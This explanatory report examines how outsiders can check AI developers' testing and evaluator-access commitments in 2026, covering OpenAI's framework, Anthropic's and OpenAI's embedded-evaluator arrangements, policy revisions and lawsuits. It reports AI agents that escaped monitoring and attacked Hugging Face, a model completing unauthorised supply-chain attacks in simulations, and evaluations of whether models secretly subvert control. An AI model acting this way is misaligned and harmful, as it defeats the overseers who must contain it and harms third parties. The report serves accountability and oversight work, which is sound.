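This evidence does not show that OpenAI broke any of the six promises. But outsiders cannot check the two most important ones, which concern whether the protections were good enough, because there is no public measure of "sufficiently". To check the clause on development, they would also need to know the date Astra first reached the Critical level and which protections were running that day.

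The mark in the fifth row would be the same even if OpenAI had used no outside evaluators, because the clause lets the company decide whether to use them.

The table omits the most definite shortfall, SecureBio's lost day of testing, because the framework contains no commitment to a number of testing days. A checker could find it in minutes by reading SecureBio's disclosure, but not from the policy alone.

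The British results are also hard to fit into the table. In simulations, Astra completed an unauthorised attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's standard safeguards were not in use, so the figure shows how the model tends to behave, but not how well customers were protected. The institute reported its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the release began, so a public check needs to be repeated about a month after release.

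The checker's letter to OpenAI could contain three questions:

- When did Astra first reach the Critical level, and which safeguards were in place then?
- How many days did each outside evaluator have with the release candidate?
- Did OpenAI remove any of the results that the framework would otherwise have required it to publish?

Anyone repeating the exercise for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, should first confirm which version of the framework applied, since OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. The system card is the place to look next. The contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, shows separate sections on internal deployment, safeguards and each of the three risk categories. OpenAI's product announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is of little use here because it mostly promotes performance and price.

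### What better reporting would add

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers helped to found, scores developers on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their models. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, although Wang and colleagues had given it no points for red-teaming a year earlier. The two studies covered different periods and asked different questions, but the contrast suggests that a general reputation for openness is not reliable evidence about testing.

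The index gives a sample answer for each question, so a company can see what would earn the point. For several questions, a company can also earn the point by explaining why it can't answer. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that OpenAI had published little of this information about o3 and o4-mini. On the first 29 indicators, which cover training data and computing power, OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it.

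Two of the missing answers are directly relevant to testing commitments. One indicator covers how a company divided computing power among the teams that built the model and prepared it for release. A separate figure for the safety teams would have made a promise like the old 20% pledge much easier to check. Another indicator covers how long the model took to build, and whether that period includes evaluation and red-teaming. Most of the index is unrelated to promises, though, and a company could gain points by disclosing that it had tested very little.

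STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, deals with the quality of individual tests. It covers chemical and biological evaluations, and asks developers to explain:

- why the test is relevant to a real threat;
- how they built and scored it;
- which version of the model they tested, and how they elicited its abilities;
- how the model performed, and how people performed on the same test;
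- how the results led to the conclusion about risk.

OpenAI's August card for GPT-5.6 gives much of this information for one test. The model answered 350 virology questions from SecureBio and received credit for a question only if it picked every correct statement and no incorrect ones. OpenAI also reports that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the company's warning levels on three of four tests for the High threshold, which explains why the company treated it as High.

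The same card shows why a standard is needed. OpenAI writes near the beginning that it uses maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities", and later that its evaluations give "a lower bound for potential capabilities". The second is right, because someone with better methods may always get more out of a model. OpenAI also counts two tests in its summary for the Critical biological threshold, but lists three in the table below it. There may be a simple explanation, such as a test with no warning level, but readers shouldn't have to guess which result counted towards the decision.

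Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into the UK institute's simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The version tested lacked the public product's guardrails against cyberattacks, and the institute described the results as a minimum. Readers can learn a good deal about how hard the testers tried from these few facts. But the article doesn't give the testing dates, so readers can't tell from it whether the institute finished before the release.

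Neither the index nor STREAM would by itself show whether a developer had kept its plan. To show that, a system card also needs a table with a row for each outside evaluator, comparing the promised days, staff, computing budget, checkpoint and type of access with what the evaluator received. The company would already have this information in its records.

### Larch-2 seen from outside

Suppose the developer of Larch-2, an invented model, publishes the reports by Fenwick and Quayside on release day. The model's system card gives only the two flattering figures, 29 days in total and the full 20 days for Fenwick. Neither report gives dates or names a checkpoint, so readers can't tell from these documents that Fenwick spent most of its time on an earlier version.

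| Clause of the plan | What a public reader can establish | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start testing six weeks before release | The release date, but not the starting date | Not determinable |
| 2. Cover three kinds of risk | Both reports describe the risks tested | Kept |
| 3. Twelve internal testers, independent of the launch manager | Only what the company claims | Not determinable |
| 4. Use Fenwick and Quayside | Both published reports | Kept |
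| 5. Give each 20 days, three staff and $200,000 of credit | Quayside had 29 − 20 = 9 days; staff and credit unknown | Partly kept |
| 6. Test the release candidate, with safeguards on and off | Nothing about the checkpoint | Not determinable |
| 7. Publish both reports and mark every removal | Both appeared on time; an unmarked removal would be invisible | Kept, as far as anyone can see |
| 8. Announce any change to the plan | No announcement | Not determinable |

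Quayside never mentioned the missing 11 days, but a reader can find them by subtraction. The reader would calculate that the evaluators had 29 of the 40 promised days, or 72.5%, when they actually had the release candidate for only 42.5% of the promised time. Fenwick, by contrast, looks like a complete success in the public documents.

The company could correct this with one line in the system card: "Fenwick, 12 days on an earlier checkpoint and 8 on the release candidate; Quayside, 9 on the release candidate." If it won't, either evaluator could publish its own figures, if its contract allows it. The rating for the checkpoint clause would then change from "not determinable" to "partly kept", and readers would know to ask about Fenwick's change of checkpoint on day 13.

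## A case: the 2026 promise of employee-like access for evaluators

Readers could check much of the Larch-2 plan because it included names, days and sums of money. The best-known promise about outside evaluators in 2026 was far less detailed. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators "employee-like access", and over the next two months both companies announced arrangements that outsiders can compare with that promise.

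### What the companies promised

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he wanted every frontier developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", such as METR. The evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether models act as their developers intend), both in finished models and during training. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now". His later steps were limits on progress agreed among companies and eventually governments, and he regarded embedded evaluators as the main way to check those limits.

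The commitment does not specify how many evaluators there would be, how they would be chosen, or which employees' access they would match. A receptionist and a head of safety, for example, have different access. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei filled some of these gaps elsewhere in the essay by proposing that evaluators have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of internal risk teams. They would also have direct access to employees and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

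Amodei's wording on duration varied. Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* quotes him promising "permanent, employee-level access", and Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* also describes the access as permanent. "Ongoing" is weaker, because the company can end an ongoing arrangement whenever it chooses.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on social media the same day. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, he called "having independent evaluators with employee-like access" a great idea and added, "we will do the same." He promised more news soon but did not say when independent evaluators would get this access. It is unclear whether "the same" covers everything in Amodei's essay, including publication without editorial control, or only independence and employee-like access,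 the two things Altman mentioned.

On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Under the accord, each company will work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which will carry out "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A committee of the company's board will receive the evaluator's reports.

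The clause does not mention employee-like access, and it lets the company choose the evaluator, set the length of the work and decide what to publish. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore keep this promise by hiring one auditor to write one confidential report for its board. Altman's pledge is much more demanding than the accord, even on the strict reading.

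### What OpenAI allowed before the pledge

OpenAI had already given outside researchers access that summer, when METR and Redwood Research tested its monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers, one from each organisation, had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Both had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

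OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed in advance to give the public only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers of the summary can't tell what, if anything, OpenAI removed. They did disclose this restriction, and said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

The pilot is a useful baseline for Altman's pledge, but it is not evidence that he kept or broke it, because the pilot ended a month before the pledge. The two researchers could look fairly deeply into one of OpenAI's systems, but they could tell the public very little about what they saw.

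### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay. Reuters reported that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The comparison with those teams largely defines "employee-like" access, because it specifies which employees' access the evaluators' should match.

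Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they are important to an assessment.

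METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. In OpenAI's summer pilot, by contrast, METR could not independently disclose redactions.

In return, METR's team works under binding agreements and apart from the rest of METR. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it probably makes it harder for the six team members to get a second opinion from colleagues on confidential evidence.

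These terms were negotiated. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they worried about trade secrets. Someone familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

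Only METR has this level of access at Anthropic. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in the lowest of the company's three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving the group more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is at an early stage, and the company is in talks with others, including Hugging Face. Amodei promised to give "a team" access, so one team is enough to keep his promise, although the AI Evaluator Forum asks for several organisations in its open letter.

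Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners. An examiner who upsets the bank keeps the job, but METR has no comparable protection.

By December 2026 Anthropic had largely kept its promise on access, with a notable exception for architecture. The arrangement was less than two months old, too new to show whether the access would be "ongoing". Anthropic also wrote the description of it, so METR's own reports will be better evidence of what the six could see in practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that work with embedded evaluators has begun and that he now wants legislation to include them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier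 Essay*, thinks both companies are doing good things but have stopped short of full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge and in the same week that California sued the company. METR's first task concerns OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

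The table compares the four agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo that thezvi quotes, and Boise State Public Radio. A dash means that neither these sources nor the accounts of Anthropic's scheme above give the term.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
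|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; promised as ongoing | Six people, four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still to be agreed | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs; alignment |
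| Access | Similar to internal risk teams, with three exclusions | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and transcripts | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |
| Staff approval | – | – | – | OpenAI must approve each person | – |
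| Contact with employees | As with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Pre-approved list; OpenAI joins in before substantive talks with others | – | Researchers who can provide context | – |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports | – | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
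| Escalation | – | – | – | OpenAI's executives and a board committee | – |

Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Its published terms are the most complete of the four and include several restrictions that do not make its own project look good. Other evaluators could follow its example by disclosing their terms as fully.

### How close is this to an employee's access?

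Unlike most employees, the evaluators will leave after a fixed period, so they will have no chance to notice changes OpenAI makes afterward. Apollo's team will still put in 24 person-months if all six members work full time, far more than evaluators had in OpenAI's summer pilot. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow the first six weeks with a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that Apollo's starting date was still unknown when the pilot was announced.

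The projects also cover much less than the job Amodei described. METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches within its chosen training run. But it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is "less expansive". Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by thezvi, calls that scope extremely narrow but considers the four collaborations a reasonable first step.

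thezvi points out that none of the four projects is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei listed that task first, and for anyone interested in testing promises it is the biggest omission. Apollo and Transluce may find that a test was badly designed. Nobody has the job of asking why SecureBio received four days with GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI had agreed to five.

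Across the four projects, the evaluators' access to technical material is fairly deep and includes unreleased models, checkpoints, source code, training data and the models' unedited reasoning. But Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This is strong evidence, since an evaluator has little reason to play down its own project. Transluce can request more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

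Employees can also read what their colleagues write to each other. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," said Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, referring to OpenAI's messaging system. This is a serious gap, because evaluators can only request documents they know exist, and staff often discuss a problem informally before anyone writes it up. OpenAI has good reason to withhold messages about customers, personnel or legal advice, but it could still open the channels in which safety staff discuss training and monitoring.

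Anthropic employees may talk to METR by default, unless the subject is on a list of exceptions, whereas OpenAI employees may have a substantive conversation with Apollo only if they are on an approved list or the company joins in. Von Arx thinks only two of the four organisations can really talk to employees at all. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, does include discussions with the researchers responsible for the work, but "based on what each evaluation needs".

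For the remaining terms, the right standard is the word "independent" in Altman's pledge, not "employee-like". Companies choose their employees, and employees generally need permission to publish what they learn at work, so an evaluator with the same rights as an employee would be of little use to the public.

Transluce's terms on staff approval are reasonable because they let OpenAI screen people for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, which are legitimate concerns.

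The redaction clause is broader. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is "non-public information", so OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove most of the evidence from its report. Apollo has somewhat better protection for unfavourable findings. Both organisations can tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do for the summer pilot. This permission is the clearest improvement in OpenAI's terms between July and November.

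The ban on publishing results from internal-only models matters because those results are a better guide to what is coming than results from released models. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in 2% of cases for a released model and 30% for an internal one. It could publish the first figure but not the second. Transluce would give both to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the complete findings.

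Transluce has a better route to the board than most employees do. It takes disagreements to its contact at OpenAI first and can then go to executives and the committee. If that doesn't work, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The published terms don't let the committee make the findings public on Transluce's behalf, but OpenAI's managers can't keep the findings from the committee.

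Goodfire's project is the least like independent evaluation. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and the primary audience is OpenAI's own staff. To thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it would be misleading to count Goodfire as a fourth outside check on the company. Thezvi also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

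### OpenAI's reply

In a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. But by November the company had examples to work from in the AI Evaluator Forum's published conditions, METR's published proposal, and Anthropic's announced terms, which included employee-like access and no veto. OpenAI could have adopted Anthropic's terms for a trial period.

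The company also says this is a first phase. "We expect to deepen these relationships over time," said Gaby Raila, a spokesperson. Expanding access gradually is a sensible way to introduce outsiders to sensitive systems, and the follow-up planned with Transluce is some evidence that OpenAI means it. But Altman's pledge did not mention phases, and OpenAI has not published a date by which evaluators will have the access he promised.

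OpenAI's best argument is that access should depend on the claim under examination. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, said the evaluators have the tools and models "most important for assessing key, relevant and timely safety claims." Apollo has four such claims to test:

- training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's control;
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not provoke subversion;
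- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

An evaluator with these claims and the right records can reach a definite conclusion, but one with broad access and no particular question might search for months. This is a reason to give evaluators a clear task as well as broad access. Employee-like access would give them a chance to discover that the company has left out an important claim, which they are unlikely to do if they see only what the agreed claims require.

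OpenAI described the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and he worries that OpenAI is retreating to the accord's weaker promise. OpenAI has exceeded the accord's requirement of one evaluator by signing up several. As of December 2026, the fairest rating for Altman's pledge is "partly kept", because OpenAI has admitted outside evaluators but has not given them employee-like access. "Broken" would be too strong because the pledge had no deadline. OpenAI could settle the matter by giving a date for full access or by announcing that it no longer intends to provide it.

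### The dismissed researchers

Some of the strongest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. thezvi reports that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. They see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in scope and access. Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He said nobody had a good answer.

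In thezvi's paraphrase, OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, with whom, and which rule it broke, and his account does not include those details. A company is entitled to dismiss employees who leak its secrets, and people who have just lost their jobs have a reason to think badly of their employer.

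But their criticism of the agreements doesn't depend on whether OpenAI treated them fairly. Transluce says its access is not employee-like, and Apollo has published its restrictions on conversations. Balesni's account of the negotiations is harder to check, although it fits Reuters' report that OpenAI sought significant control over publication.

The dismissals may also affect the evaluations, because an employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders will probably be careful with Apollo, even if the employee is on the approved list. A good remedy would be a written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, with a promise that nobody will be disciplined for following it. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team as colleagues, with three listed exceptions, is fairly close to such a rule.

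### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

None of the statements these four companies made in September amounts to Altman's pledge. The heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, but endorsing an essay does not commit a company to admit evaluators. Elon Musk's endorsement was the sentence "Dario is right."

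Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, so they have promised to work with at least one outside auditor or evaluator. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step. Microsoft did not sign it.

Google and Meta also let outsiders see internal models when they took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report in February and March. The terms of that exercise would fill the access, redaction and publication rows of the table, but it predates the pledges by months.

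The endorsements, the accord and METR's exercise don't show whether any of the four companies had admitted embedded evaluators by December 2026. An outsider could ask each company for the terms in the table, starting with the evaluator's name. Google, Meta and xAI could decline without breaking the accord's clause on evaluators, which doesn't require them to publish anything.

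## What happens when a commitment is changed or broken

Most developers can rewrite their testing policies without anyone else's consent, so a company may be able to remove a commitment instead of breaking it. Anthropic did this with its best-known commitment, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy included the pledge, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Under the new version, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

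Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops while its competitors carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Critics could answer that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, as it does when rivals are close. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. It announced the change openly, so this was a revision rather than a breach, but people who had relied on the old promise can no longer do so.

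OpenAI's framework already contained the exception described earlier, which lets the company lower its safeguards after a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. The rationale is that strict safeguards at one company prevent little harm once customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. One objection is that the clause gives the most careless developer some influence over everyone else. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that requirement with very weak ones.

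Neither provision mentions testing time, but the same competitive argument applies. A company whose rival launches in June will find it hard to give evaluators three more weeks in July. OpenAI could cut the time without using its exception, because it doesn't commit to a number of days in its framework.

### Finding out that a policy has changed

The safest way to find what changed is to compare the full text of the version in force at release with a copy archived on the day of the promise. A company's change log helps locate changes, but the company writes it and may describe a serious cut as a clarification. The checker should then compare the date of the change with the dates of testing and release to see whether the company already had results when it made the change.

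California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers who materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could still weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the new text on 30 March. Until then, outsiders would be checking the release against rules the company had already replaced.

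Comparing versions will also miss a change in how a company interprets its own words. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had classed as High for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that California law had made those commitments binding. OpenAI said it had complied. Fortune added in an update that OpenAI had used the model's safety report, or system card, to clarify what it called ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. The wording may well have been ambiguous, but OpenAI clarified it in a document about a model it wanted to release. Finding such changes therefore requires reading the system card as well as the policy.

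### Six ways to respond to a breach

The table lists the possible responses, starting with the weakest. Several can happen at once.

| Route | Who can act | What they need to show | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone | Nothing in court, though readers will want dates and documents | The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI |
| Staff disclosure | Employees | For protection under SB 53, reasonable cause to believe there is a violation or a serious danger | Public criticism by former OpenAI staff |
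| The board | Directors; state attorneys general if a nonprofit is involved | Directors need no proof; officials need a breach of charitable duties or of an agreement | Pressure from two attorneys general in 2025 |
| A customer's contract | The customer | That the contract includes the promise and the developer broke it | Not the basis of the lawsuits described below |
| Consumer-protection law | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and some private parties | A misleading statement or unfair conduct | Suits by California and Florida; a federal inquiry |
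| AI statutes | Mainly state attorneys general and the European Commission | Failure to do what the statute, or the developer's own framework, requires | Accusations under SB 53 |

Publicity is quick, and it can affect a company that no regulator is investigating. In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second accusation. It said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Readers can test an accusation like this fairly easily by looking for the assessments.

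An accuser can face legal and insurance problems, however. In autumn 2025, before either accusation, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, in its litigation with Elon Musk. Johnston said the company wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas. Johnston later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover his organisation because of news coverage of the dispute. A small group that plans to publish scores for companies' promises should have legal help and insurance in place first.

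Employees know things that aren't in any published document, such as when an evaluator's account actually started working. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, to federal authorities or inside the company. The protection doesn't cover every conversation with an outsider, and a third-party evaluator's staff have to rely on their contract. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) invites anyone with information about AI security incidents to contact the office.

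A board can delay a launch or dismiss a chief executive without proving anything to a court, but it may be reluctant to do so because directors also want the company to succeed. OpenAI's link to a nonprofit foundation gives its board an additional, unusual reason to take safety promises seriously. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce this, according to WTOP's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025).

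California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when the company restructured. The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing POLITICO. OpenAI can rewrite its own framework alone but needs the state's consent to change this agreement.

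Contracts could do more than they do now to enforce testing plans. A hospital group buying Larch-2, the invented model from earlier sections, could attach the testing plan to its contract and reserve the right to cancel if either evaluator received fewer than 20 days. To cancel, it would only need to prove that Quayside received nine days. A customer this large can negotiate its terms, but ordinary subscribers have to accept the standard ones.

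Without such a clause, a public promise is rarely a contract with everyone who reads it. But in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii describes asking a federal court to hold OpenAI to standards the company "has publicly endorsed".

### When a broken promise becomes a deceptive one

Governments can use consumer-protection law to act on a public promise even where no AI statute covers it. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". To prove that a practice was fraudulent, a state prosecutor has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

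Breaking a promise doesn't automatically meet that test. Suppose the developer of Larch-2 sincerely promised 20 days of testing and then ran late. A prosecutor would have a stronger case with evidence that the developer never intended to provide the 20 days, or that it later presented the promise as kept. Even an accurate claim that two evaluators had "29 days in total" might mislead customers if it hid that they had the release candidate for only 17. A commitment to publish a statement of adherence after the tests strengthens the original promise because it makes the company state facts that a prosecutor can compare with its records.

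Florida's case against OpenAI comes closest to a dispute about testing time. The Florida Attorney General sued the company and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law and on other grounds. The suit has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida alleges that OpenAI spent one week on an evaluation of GPT-4o that needed months, and that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes the state's claim that the earlier launch date made "proper safety testing impossible".

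OpenAI had promised no minimum testing period, so Florida has to argue that a week was too little, which requires expert opinion about what a week of testing can achieve. If OpenAI had published a minimum number of days, the argument would be partly about whether the testing lasted that long.

Florida has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless the company accepts third-party oversight and other conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court agreed, outside evaluation would become compulsory for OpenAI, and a judge would set the terms.

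### California's complaint against OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October and sued it on 16 November 2026. His suit makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, includes an allegation that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The second is that unsafe testing amounts to a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

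The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI does not include a separate claim for breach of a published safety policy. Its caption cites the unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53, and its introduction does not name the Preparedness Framework. In the introduction, the state does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but that phrase could cover procedures the public has never seen. The state also alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

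With this approach, the state doesn't have to find a clause in the framework that OpenAI clearly broke, which would be difficult with so many escape phrases, but it does have to show that the assurances were misleading. The alleged assurances concern how OpenAI contained and monitored its models, not which outsiders would test them or for how long, so a victory would establish little about named evaluators or testing days.

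The financial penalties may be small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each person who received a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

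Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, sees two more important possible results. A judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could lead to a fuller account of what happened. For anyone checking promises, discovery might be more useful than the penalty, since it can produce the logs and messages that system cards leave out. Myrow adds that the public may never see this evidence if the parties settle before trial.

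OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the news agency that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. OpenAI also denies the state's claim that it stonewalled the investigation. It says it briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has found no other incident as severe.

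It is fair to point out that every laboratory has the same problem when discussing how hard the problem is or why the state chose OpenAI as the defendant. The point is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, because that claim depends on what OpenAI said about its own testing. The point may even help Bonta argue that the attack was foreseeable. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

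Four nonprofits have brought a private suit against a wider group of companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and begins with the summer's incidents rather than with promises about testing. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, so the nonprofits may have to show such a loss, which Bonta does not have to do.

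### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. At the end of September 2026, a senior official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over such acts and potential harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

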